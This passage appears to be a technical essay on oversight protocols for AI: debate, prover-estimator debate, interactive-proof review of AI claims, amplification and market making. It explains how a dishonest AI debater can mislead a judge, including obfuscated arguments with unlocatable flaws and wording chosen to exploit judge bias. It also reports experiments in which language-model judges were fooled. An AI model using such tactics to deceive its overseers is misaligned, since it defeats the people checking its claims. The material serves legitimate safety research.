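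A dishonest debater can also waste the honest one's turns. Someone arguing against the car might truthfully point out that a warning light is on. The honest debater then has to show that the light is faulty. If doing so takes five facts, answering one misleading remark uses up five turns.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such problems by reversing the order of speaking and seeing whether the debaters' rewards change much. If they do, the debate is probably far from the truth. By this test, commitment made the digit debates more trustworthy. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. But the test misses some failures, such as the debate about the machine, where the judge reaches the same wrong estimate whoever speaks first.

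### What a chosen fact is worth

The judge in a feature debate updates on each fact as if nobody had selected it, which can be a serious mistake. If a reliable car passes any given test 90% of the time and an unreliable one 45% of the time, a pass on a randomly chosen test doubles the odds that the car is reliable. But after ten independent tests, a seller can show at least one pass for 99.7% of unreliable cars, so a pass chosen by the seller is almost no evidence that the car is reliable.

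A buyer who knows that a car was put through ten tests can ask for all the results and treat any missing one as a failure. The seller of a good car then has a reason to show every result. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision-maker who understands such incentives and is well informed may not need competing advocates. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough.

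Judges who don't have time to see all the evidence can reduce their errors by choosing a better rule for what should persuade them. In one example in Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), *Debates and Decisions*, an expert has reported which of two television channels is better on each of the five weekdays. Suppose the listener wants the channel that won more days, and the advocate for channel A has time to show two genuine reports. If the listener accepts any two favourable reports, they will be wrong in the 10 of 32 cases where A won exactly two days. The listener can instead demand two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or both Thursday's and Friday's. A can always meet this demand if it won at least three days, but can meet it in only four of the 10 cases where it won two.

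Glazer and Rubinstein prove that it is better still for one side to show one report and the other to reply with one. Under the best rules, the strength of a reply depends on which report it answers, even though the days are unrelated. A judge who only counts favourable reports is therefore less accurate, even though every report is genuine.

A prover can also use the choice of evidence as a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) considers a prover, Merlin, who shows a judge, Arthur, one part of each image. If every image contains both a fish and a piece of fruit, Merlin can show the fish for one class and the fruit for the other. Fish and fruit are equally common in both classes, so Arthur classifies every image correctly only because he knows the code.

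A second prover, Morgana, can break this code by showing Arthur the fruit when Merlin would have shown the fish. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) explains that if even the best opponent can almost never mislead Arthur or make Merlin fail, the features Merlin shows determine the right class for almost all images. So an opponent is useful even when nobody can fake the evidence.

### Accepting a claim only after passed checks

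*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for a person reviewing a single AI system's claim. The reviewer may ask any question, but the AI's answer counts as evidence only if it passes a check that a false claim would fail with known probability.

Two numbers describe each check. If the claim is false and the person makes no mistakes, it passes with probability at most q, whatever the AI does. The person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so the chance that a false claim gets through is at most

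q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The review starts with an evidence value of 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the maximum risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. They reject it if any check fails or the rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk of accepting a false claim never exceeds δ, even if the AI has unlimited computing power and adapts its answers.

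A true claim can still fail if the AI gives a poor answer or the person makes a mistake. If the AI answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, the chance of acceptance is at least a × c multiplied over all the rounds needed. Adding checks therefore weakens the guarantee for true claims, though it gives better protection against false ones.

One example is a claim that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The person picks a random list t of zeros and ones and uses an exact calculator to compare A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The other example is a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists all 100 requirements in advance, such as no speaker being in two places at once, then draws one at random and compares the AI's answer with the original records. With δ at 5%, the two reviews need very different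 numbers of checks.

| Claim and method | Most a false claim can pass one check (q̄) | Passed checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, random t each time | About 50% | 5 |
| Schedule, random requirement each time | 99.1% | 332 |
| Schedule, random requirement a fifth of the time | 99.82% | 1,663 |

In the last row, the organizer spends the other rounds on follow-up questions, which don't count toward the bound. The schedule rows assume that the organizer does 90% of checks correctly. An organizer with time for 20 rounds can't finish either review. Even with more time, a true schedule's guaranteed probability of passing all 332 checks is only 0.9³³², less than one in a quadrillion. As with the contract that has one disastrous clause, it would be quicker to check every item once, or to have an honest opponent name the bad one.

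The protocol addresses a computation gap but doesn't supply missing facts. Zhang and colleagues note that checking a source doesn't show that the source is correct, and they exclude claims whose evidence is unavailable. The person also needs a complete list of requirements and a value for c that is justified even when the AI words its answers to make mistakes more likely. Nobody has yet measured whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

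Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questions another without the prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without change. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. They suggest that the questioner may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

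### When a few fact checks make the judge worse

Another experiment with language models suggests that a little real evidence can be worse than none. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had read the descriptions, debated each question three times. The judge, which had not read them, was either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could check a limited number of factual claims from the debate with another copy of the 70B model, which looked at the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

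| Fact checks allowed | Debates the liar won, 70B judge | Debates the liar won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

Most of these figures come from 318 debates, and the 70B judge's jump from 1.9% to 8.8% is too large to be chance. The 0% comes from only 39 debates, and a sample that small would contain no failures almost half the time even if the true rate were 1.9%.

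The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without fact checks but wrong with them. For the 70B judge, about 60% of these errors began when the fact checker marked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater as false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention any dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checker replied "no", which made the honest debater seem to be lying. Because the checker was sometimes wrong, this judge didn't have authentic evidence.

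In about 80% of its errors, the 8B judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a correct "yes", and concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, such a check would not count as evidence, because the statement would pass whichever answer was right. The judge needed to take into account that a debater with a weak case will still make many true statements.

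The 70B judge's success without any fact checks is compatible with the two-worlds argument, in which the liar is free to invent facts. In a sample debate about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy, by contrast, the dishonest debater accepted the other side's production figures and only called them misleading. Debaters trained to win might learn to make up different figures, and the judge would then depend much more on its fact checks.

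## Arguments whose flaw no debater can locate

The honest debater can refute a false argument by naming a wrong step only after finding one. In the oracle protocols, Bob finds the step by running the whole procedure M, which is impossible if M is too long to write out in steps that people can judge.

### An oracle that can say "I don't know"

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends the oracle model to cover this case. The human oracle can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A second oracle represents what the debaters know. It agrees with the human oracle whenever people have an answer, and answers some questions that people can't. A program can break each of the second oracle's answers into steps that people can judge, and a function gives the number of steps for a question of a given length.

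Suppose an AI system checks a bridge design in 1,000 steps, and people would need 1,000 smaller steps to check each one. The full version for human readers has a million steps. A debate could avoid writing most of them:

1. Alice writes out her 1,000 steps.
2. Bob names one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands only that step into 1,000 smaller ones.
4. Bob names one of these, and the judge checks it.

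Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four levels of 1,000 steps each, she would write 4,000 instead of a trillion.

The saving depends on Bob choosing the step that contains the error. Alice can write "yes" or "no" where the debaters' oracle would return "I don't know", and Bob, who consults the same oracle, can't tell whether her answer is correct. If she does this at all 1,000 steps and gets exactly one wrong, Bob may have to expand every step to find it, which brings the total back to a million.

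### How people produced such arguments

The problem came up in practice before anyone wrote down this model. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on the debates about physics problems that had led to cross-examination. Even with it, dishonest debaters could build long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute. *Debate update* found that people could create this difficulty on purpose, in ordinary language, for every physics question the team had been studying.

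The method is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks an unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, as far as anyone can tell, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together the two claims imply F. Exactly one of them is false, and nobody knows which. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement with even odds of being true. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

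In a physics debate, the dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about even odds of being true if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim also has to sound like something an honest debater would say.

An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one whose flaw no debater can locate. It too may be long, and a mistake at any step may ruin it. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, while the other says it contains a mistake they can't find. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments for comparison. With less than half of it written out, each already had about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final question to favour the honest side.

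### A product of two secret primes

Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes only the product, N. Alice says that N is prime, and Bob says that it isn't. Bob knows he is right because the Miller–Rabin test shows that N isn't prime, though it doesn't reveal a factor.

Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller secret prime lies in one of the intervals. Bob must choose one interval to dispute, and Alice then divides it into 1,000 smaller ones.

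After about 100 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can test by division. If Bob chooses at random, his chance of ending at the secret prime is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. If he could reliably choose the right interval, he could factor N in 100 choices, but no published method can factor such a number in a practical amount of time. The 2018 debate about counting primes has the same structure, except that Bob is assumed to know the true count in every interval.

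Bob can present his own argument, which consists of the test result and a proof that the test works. But Alice can reply that one step of that proof must be wrong, though she can't say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a real judge. Bob could explain that mathematicians would have found a mistake in the short proof, but that nobody would expect to find a factor of N even if one existed. The judge could also run the test. Barnes and Christiano worry more about questions where the honest argument is as long and complicated as the dishonest one.

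### Why a better-informed judge is no better off

The judge has enough information to find the factors of N, because N determines them, but lacks the computation. In the PSPACE theorem, the debaters do the computation that the judge can't, but here they can't factor N either.

Giving the judge more facts doesn't solve this problem. A judge who knew all of number theory would be in Bob's position, certain that Alice is wrong but unable to say where. The only fact that would settle the matter is a factor of N, which is what the missing calculation would produce. More time would help only if it let the judge check a large share of the argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that in that case the debaters could simply write out their arguments in full for an AI system trained to imitate a human checker.

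It would help the judge to know whether the debaters would have found a mistake if there were one. If they would have, Bob's failure to name one would be good evidence that Alice is right. An experienced physicist may have a sense of which arguments are easy to check, but that sense comes from working through many problems, and a debater can't easily justify it to a layperson.

The 2018 result is therefore much weaker when the debaters have limited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use randomness. They add that the judge can still trust arguments small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and arguments that can be wrong only if they contain many flaws.

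### Planting problems with known answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is only pretending to know. He multiplies two new primes and asks a copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, about the product's factors. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy answers wrongly, he can move the debate to the new number and win.

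This requires Bob to *plant* a solution, which means creating a problem together with its answer. The planted problem must also look like the ones in the debate. If Bob chooses his primes in a slightly unusual way, Alice may notice and truthfully reply "I don't know".

Bob can't plant a solution to every kind of problem. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any text into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string. Suppose the problem is to find a text w that, combined with a given text x, produces a string of zeros. To plant a solution, Bob would need a pair of texts that produces zeros, and finding one is infeasible. But if the target can be any string, Bob can choose x and w at random and use their hash as the target.

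The post also considers a rule that would make planting possible for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Bob picks a question and a possible solution at random. If the solution passes the check, he asks Alice for one that passes, and if it fails, he asks for one that fails. But this can turn an easy problem into a very hard one. A computer can quickly tell whether a network has a route of at most 20 links between two points, but no fast method is known for deciding whether a large network has a route with more than a given number of links that never visits a point twice. An honest Alice would then have to admit that she doesn't know the answer, even though the test is meant to expose liars.

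A reader of the post pointed out that Alice could also answer "I don't know" to every planted problem. This would count against her only if the planted problem were about as hard as the original. According to the reply under the post, the researchers don't know how to state that condition usefully or make the protocol work, but a different protocol with better properties is forthcoming.

### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

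In the later protocol, from "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts and also chooses which part to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true.

Before the first round, Alice answers the question and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A trusted source of randomness draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

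1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into sub-claims, with an agreed rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The source of randomness draws an answer to each sub-claim from Bob's probabilities, and together these answers give a verdict of 1 or 0 on the current claim. Alice's payoff is the difference between this verdict and Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. It counts in her favour if she called the direction correctly and against her if she didn't.
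5. Alice chooses one sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human answer replaces the drawn verdict. Bob loses whatever Alice gains in these rounds.

In the factoring debate, for example, suppose Alice uses ten intervals, each equally likely to contain the factor as far as either debater can tell. Bob gives a probability of 0 that N is prime and 90% to each claim that an interval has no factor. If he treated the ten claims as independent, the probability that all were true, and so that N was prime, would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, instead of 0. He therefore makes his later estimates depend on the earlier answers, because if the first nine intervals have no factor, the tenth must have one.

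Suppose Alice picks an interval, says that 90% is too low, and someone checks. Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. To gain on average, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

### How a lying estimator loses

Conversely, Bob may refuse to believe a true claim from an honest Alice. The protocol checks whether his estimates are consistent from one round to the next, and raises the stakes each time.

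The guarantee depends on *stability*, a limit on how much errors in the sub-claims can affect the claim. The paper's proof uses a version in which, if Bob is wrong by at most ε on each sub-claim, the probability he implies for the claim is wrong by at most ρε. Here ρ is the fractional block sensitivity from the protocol of Li and colleagues.

Suppose nine sub-claims are all true and the claim needs a majority of them. Five would have to be false to make the claim false. If Bob is wrong by 10 percentage points on each sub-claim, he can lower the claim's probability by at most 9 × 10 / 5 = 18 points, so ρ is 1.8. If the claim needs all nine, he can lower its probability by up to 90 points, so ρ is 9.

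With ρ = 4, the stake quadruples in each of five rounds. Suppose Alice's claim is true but Bob gives it a probability of only 20%, an error of 80 percentage points. To keep his estimates consistent, he must be wrong by at least 20 points on some sub-claim, and Alice picks the one where his error is largest.

| Stage | Stake | Bob's smallest possible error on the claim in play, in percentage points |
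|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1/1,024 | 80 |
| Round 2 | 1/256 | 20 |
| Round 3 | 1/64 | 5 |
| Round 4 | 1/16 | 1.25 |
| Round 5 | 1/4 | 0.31 |
| Human answer | 1 | 0.08 |

At each stage, Bob's error can shrink to a quarter of its size, but the stake grows fourfold. Alice gains at least 0.0008 on average, whether Bob starts telling the truth in round 1 or keeps lying until the human answer. This is more than the 0.0002 she lost in the opening reward because of his lie.

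### The theorem and Bob's workload

The theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average over d rounds, whatever Bob does. In the other direction, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob holds her average payoff over all questions below

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as the designer likes if Bob does more computation. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, apart from a small share of questions. The second half doesn't require stability, so a dishonest Alice can't profit by choosing a fragile argument.

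Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computational effort as comparable to Alice's, but this holds only if each claim has few sub-claims. In their proof, Bob must track a probability for every combination of answers. There are 512 combinations for nine sub-claims and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 99. Bob's computation also grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice earns 1/4,096. The payoffs reward honesty only if η is smaller than that, which makes 1/η² more than 16 million.

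The proof doesn't provide a way to build Bob either. It starts with estimates that assign every combination of answers the same probability, looks for a pattern Alice could exploit, corrects the estimates, and repeats. The number of corrections is limited no matter how hard the problem is, so a reasonably small Bob exists. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find Bob some other way.

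Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if Alice can see the flaw and Bob can't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

### True claims that need fragile arguments

The stability condition excludes long proofs. A valid proof with 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, has ρ = 1,000. Bob can reject it by putting a small probability of error on each step, and Alice can't recover much by pointing to any one of them. Barnes commented on the announcement that the protocol therefore doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes wanted a way to recognize the honest ones. (The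 condition in the announcement was stricter still, since it required errors to shrink on the way up from the sub-claims to the claim.)

Later work suggests this limit is hard to avoid. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob wins against the 1,000 intervals without knowing anything about factoring, because he only has to show that one false sub-claim would reverse the conclusion. He would win against the valid 1,000-step proof in the same way. Their lower bound applies to any protocol that can only query human judgment. They suggest looking for protocols that exploit Alice's own computational limits, or that use more than answers to queries. Using more than answers might require something like reading the code behind human judgment, which they consider implausible.

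Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that independent evidence can make an argument stable. Alice replaces each question for a human with many questions about separate pieces of evidence, and the majority answer is used. The evidence their theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They leave open how often real questions have stable arguments.

### What the judge has to know

The judge answers one small question at the end of each debate and never has to find a flaw or estimate a probability. A computer can compare Bob's estimates between rounds. People still have to recognize whether a proposed breakdown is valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims would settle the claim.

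If Alice relies on independent evidence for stability, the judge also has to know that the evidence is independent. Suppose she cites 30 studies that all use the same faulty survey. They may all agree on a false conclusion, and asking people about each study separately won't reveal the common source. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on independence when Alice uses this method, and that queries to the oracle can't establish it. A protocol designed for a judge with limited computation can therefore leave the judge without information about where the evidence came from.

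Charlie Steiner, another commenter, raised the further problem of human bias. He imagined people who rate every negatively worded claim as improbable. Alice could word her sub-claims so that these people's answers contradict each other. Bob would then lose either by disagreeing with the human answers or by predicting them and contradicting himself. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and didn't offer a defence within the protocol.

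### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, as prover and estimator. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and larger models provided the answers to the final claims. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, to approximate the theorem's assumption that Bob responds to a fixed Alice. The training didn't produce truthful debate. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed nothing useful.

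Guan and Hou argue that small models aren't the only cause, and that ordinary training may not reach the equilibrium the theorem describes. Their experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion because it used one tiny model, and the estimator learned from labels on the sub-claims rather than from the protocol's payoffs. In the untrained baseline, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. The experiment also didn't test how the protocol handles obfuscated arguments, because any competent reader of the passage could answer the questions.

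## What amplification and market making assume the human already knows

Prover-estimator debate ends with a person answering one small question. Two other proposals for supervising AI also build hard answers out of small human judgments. In *amplification*, a person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of an AI model. In *market making*, one model predicts what a person will finally think, while another looks for arguments that would make the prediction wrong. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worked out which complexity classes these schemes can decide. Some schemes go well beyond PSPACE, the class that ordinary debate can decide, but every proof assumes that the person can already judge the last small step.

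### Training a model on answers it helped to produce

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how a human H could train a model X by amplification. H splits a question into subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the replies. X then learns to predict the combined answer. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. X learns these answers too, and the range of questions it can handle gradually grows.

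Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* describes an idealized limit of this process, called HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"). A person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. So the person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. Training can only approximate HCH, because each further level of copies takes another round of training.

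### Predicting where the human will end up

Hubinger proposed market making in *AI safety via market making*. It uses two models, M and Adv:

1. M predicts what the person will think about a question at the end of the process.
2. Adv writes an argument designed to move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction.
3. M reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat this until M's predictions stop changing.

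The developers then discard Adv and use M to answer questions.

The name "market making" comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share that pays a dollar if the person ends up saying "yes" costs 40 cents, and a trader knows an argument that would raise the chance of a "yes" to 70%. The trader can buy shares, make the argument, and gain 30 cents a share on average. Once no argument offers a profit, the price reflects everything anyone could say to the person. Adv must optimize only for the current round, because otherwise it could earn more by releasing its information in tiny pieces. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models and presents it as an alternative to debate.

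A stable prediction shows what the person would believe after hearing the arguments. That belief may still be false, and one risk Hubinger lists is that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

### What it means to access a class

In Hubinger's definition, a scheme *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human H has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer the problem correctly. A model is optimal if it does as well as possible at whatever the scheme trains it to do. H can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, and can query the model in a single step. The model has unlimited computing power.

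H trusts the model's answer only on the assumption that training has produced an optimal model, and doesn't need to be able to verify the answer. The strategy can also differ between problems, so someone must already know the right one, as in the 2018 theorem on debate.

### One machine step per call

Hubinger's first proof for amplification has H run a single step of a Turing machine and ask the model about the rest. Take a machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It reads one bit at a time and remembers only "even" or "odd". For the string 1101, H's strategy produces this chain of questions:

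| Question to H | What H does |
|---|---|
| Even so far, 1101 left to read | Reads a 1 and asks M about "odd so far, 101 left" |
| Odd so far, 101 left to read | Reads a 1 and asks M about "even so far, 01 left" |
| Even so far, 01 left to read | Reads a 0 and asks M about "even so far, 1 left" |
| Even so far, 1 left to read | Reads a 1 and asks M about "odd so far, nothing left" |
| Odd so far, nothing left to read | Answers "no" |

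In every row but the last, H copies M's reply. Amplification trains M to match H, so an optimal M satisfies

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

H answers "no" to the last question without help, so M must also answer "no" to it. H copies that "no" when answering the question before it, so M must answer "no" there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier question, back to the original one, for any machine that eventually stops.

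The proof depends on H being able to answer some question without M. Suppose that H, when asked for 6 × 7, asks M for 7 × 6 and copies the reply, and when asked for 7 × 6, asks M for 6 × 7 and copies that reply. M then satisfies the equation even if it answers 50 to both questions.

(A circular question can still help during training if H has some facts to test the reply against. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues on finding the shortest route through a network, the procedure standing in for H asks the model the same question it has just received. It then compares the reply with another candidate, sometimes a random neighbouring point, and checks that both are really neighbours.)

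### From PSPACE to every decidable problem

In the strategy above, each question contains the machine's whole memory. H has only polynomial time to copy it, so the proof covers only PSPACE.

EXP is the class of problems that a machine can solve in exponential time. It contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP, though nobody has proved that it is larger than PSPACE. A machine that runs for exponential time can fill more tape than H could copy, so Hubinger has H ask about one cell at a time. H can ask for the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step i, or for the symbol j cells away from the head. To answer a question about step i, H asks M about the head and its two neighbouring cells at step i − 1 and applies the machine's rule. H can ask about any step in a run of 10³⁰ steps, because the step's number has at most 31 digits. At step 0, H needs no help, because the machine is in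 its starting state and the tape is blank.

At first Hubinger used this method only for market making, and credited amplification with PSPACE. Six days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger showed that it works for amplification too. (The printed strategy gives the old symbol for a cell that the machine has just overwritten. This must be a slip, and H can correct it by giving the new symbol.)

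The schemes can solve a still larger class of problems with *pointers*, which Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains. A pointer is a reference to a piece of text that H can pass on without reading or open one part at a time. H could therefore help to sort a list of a million items without seeing the whole list. If pointers link the cells of the machine's tape, H opens only the cell under the head, so the length of the tape no longer matters. Amplification and market making then access R, the class of decidable problems, which are those that some machine always solves eventually.

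In the market-making proofs, H listens only to arguments of a fixed form, such as "The answer is 'no' because one step leads from this state to that one, and M predicts 'no' there." H checks the step and looks up M's prediction. If M is wrong anywhere along the chain of states, consider its wrong prediction closest to the end. M is right about the next state, so Adv can cite its correct prediction there and change H's mind. An M that Adv can't exploit is therefore right about every state.

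| Scheme | Class it accesses |
|---|---|
| Imitating the human, without help | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification without pointers | EXP |
| Market making without pointers | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R |

Hubinger's classes are lower bounds and the schemes rely on different assumptions, so the table doesn't show that amplification is better than debate. The judge in a debate doesn't have to trust either debater, whereas H in amplification copies M's replies because M is optimal. Some problems in EXP provably have no polynomial-time solution, so no efficient model can be optimal on them, and Hubinger's proofs don't cover a model that is only nearly optimal.

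### When the last question isn't a machine step

A *leaf judgment* is a small question that remains after a claim has been broken down, and that the human, H, must answer unaided. In all these proofs, H only has to know how the machine starts and stops and apply one of its rules, which H always does correctly. The questions that people want AI to help with often break down into other kinds of leaf judgment.

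Suppose the leaf is "Is this study sound?" H can read the study and form an opinion, so the equation for M still determines an answer. But the proof assumes that H is right about the last step, and here H has only an opinion. The proof therefore shows only that M's answer follows from H's opinions, so if H overlooks a type of flaw, M's answer will not account for it either.

Now suppose the leaf is "What does this compound do to the liver?" and H doesn't know. If H guesses that it is harmless, an optimal M repeats the guess. If H admits not knowing, so does M, and whoever asked gets no answer. If H simply passes the question to M, the proof has no base case, and any answer is optimal, just as 50 was for 6 × 7.

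Even if M has learned from its training data that the compound damages the liver, amplification rewards M for giving H's answer. If H would have said "harmless", an M that reports the damage scores worse than one that omits it, unless the developers have given H the same knowledge.

In market making, Adv could tell H about the damage, but H can't check the claim. If H ignores such claims, H's view never changes, and M predicts H's initial view. If H believes them, Adv can argue for damage in one round and against it in the next, and nothing ensures that M settles on the truth. In debate, a liar can say whatever an honest debater would say if the compound had the opposite effect. A larger complexity class doesn't help, because even a scheme that accesses R can't reveal what the compound does unless H knows rules from which someone could compute its effect.

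Relying on H's answers weakens the proof less when the leaf question is a value judgment, because H's considered answer may be the standard that the model ought to meet. In Christiano and colleagues' example of comparing two designs for a public transport system, some subquestions concern how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones.

### Breaking a question down adds no facts

The failure with the compound doesn't depend on how H divides the question, or into how many parts. Suppose a tree of people answers a question, and some of them may consult an outside source such as a database.

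1. A person at the bottom of the tree sees a question and any replies from the source. Their answer depends only on these and on what they already know.
2. A person one level up also sees the answers from below. Those answers bring in nothing except what the people below know and what the source told them.
3. The same is true at every higher level. The final answer therefore depends only on the original question, the people and the source.
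4. As with the coin that only the debaters saw, two possible worlds that agree on all three get the same answer. If the compound is toxic in one and harmless in the other, the tree is wrong in one of them.

The argument holds for any number of levels, so it also covers HCH. Each fact has to enter a tree through a person or a source, but the tree can still combine what a toxicologist knows with what a liver surgeon knows, and draw conclusions that neither would have had time to reach.

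The experiments by Christiano and colleagues show explicitly where H's knowledge enters. One of their five toy tasks can be pictured as 64 people passing a parcel. Each person always passes it to the same recipient, and no two people share a recipient. The question is who holds the parcel after, say, 40 passes. H asks who holds it after 20 passes and then who holds it 20 passes later, and the model splits those questions in the same way. Eventually H has to ask whom a particular person passes to, which Christiano and colleagues call a *primitive question*. H immediately receives the correct answer without the model's involvement. Without those answers, H could not rule out any of about 10⁸⁹ possible patterns of passing.

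With those answers, a model trained by amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits the questions, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. However, a hand-written program played the part of H, so the experiments don't show whether people can break down real questions.

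In practice, primitive questions rarely have guaranteed answers. One branch of the transport comparison leads to the question of how many people use the current system. If nobody has counted them, H can split the question by station and by hour, but nobody can answer those questions either. Ought also starts by assuming that the question contains everything needed to answer it, then suggests letting people search Google or Wikipedia for facts that change slowly. The tree's answer is then only as reliable as what those searches return.

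The same distinction helps show when a tree of ordinary people can replace an expert's intuition. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes how the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan solved a problem in a flash. A street has houses numbered 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan gave a formula for every street of this kind. The tree might never think of the formula, but it could test all 451 values of n and find house 204 on a street of 288, because the question determines the answer. It can't use this method to replace a chemist's hunch that a compound is toxic, because the hunch rests on facts the chemist learned from handling hundreds of similar compounds, and the question doesn't contain those facts.

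### Who asks and who can object

Amplification also requires H to know what to ask. Someone who has never heard that grapefruit juice interferes with some medicines won't ask what a patient drinks at breakfast. In a debate, an opponent can raise the point, and in market making Adv can. Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated model could eventually suggest subquestions. But a model trained by amplification learns to suggest the ones H would have chosen with its help, so its suggestions save H work more than they add new knowledge.

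| | Debate | Amplification | Market making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subquestions | The debaters | The human, perhaps with the model's help | The adversary, within the forms of argument the human accepts |
| Leaf judgments behind one answer | Usually one | One for each branch that reaches a leaf | At least one for each argument that rests on a leaf |
| Who can object to a false answer | The opposing debater | Nobody, in the basic scheme | The adversary, in a later round |

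In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion. Christiano and colleagues point out that these copies have no conflicting interests to manage, unlike people in an organization. But they also have no reason to look for one another's mistakes. Ought warns that a wrong answer low in the tree of subquestions can spread upwards if the people who use it aren't careful. It suggests, among other things, letting people revise any earlier answer and then updating everything that relied on it. This would catch a careless slip, but a reviser who shares the original person's false belief would leave the answer unchanged.

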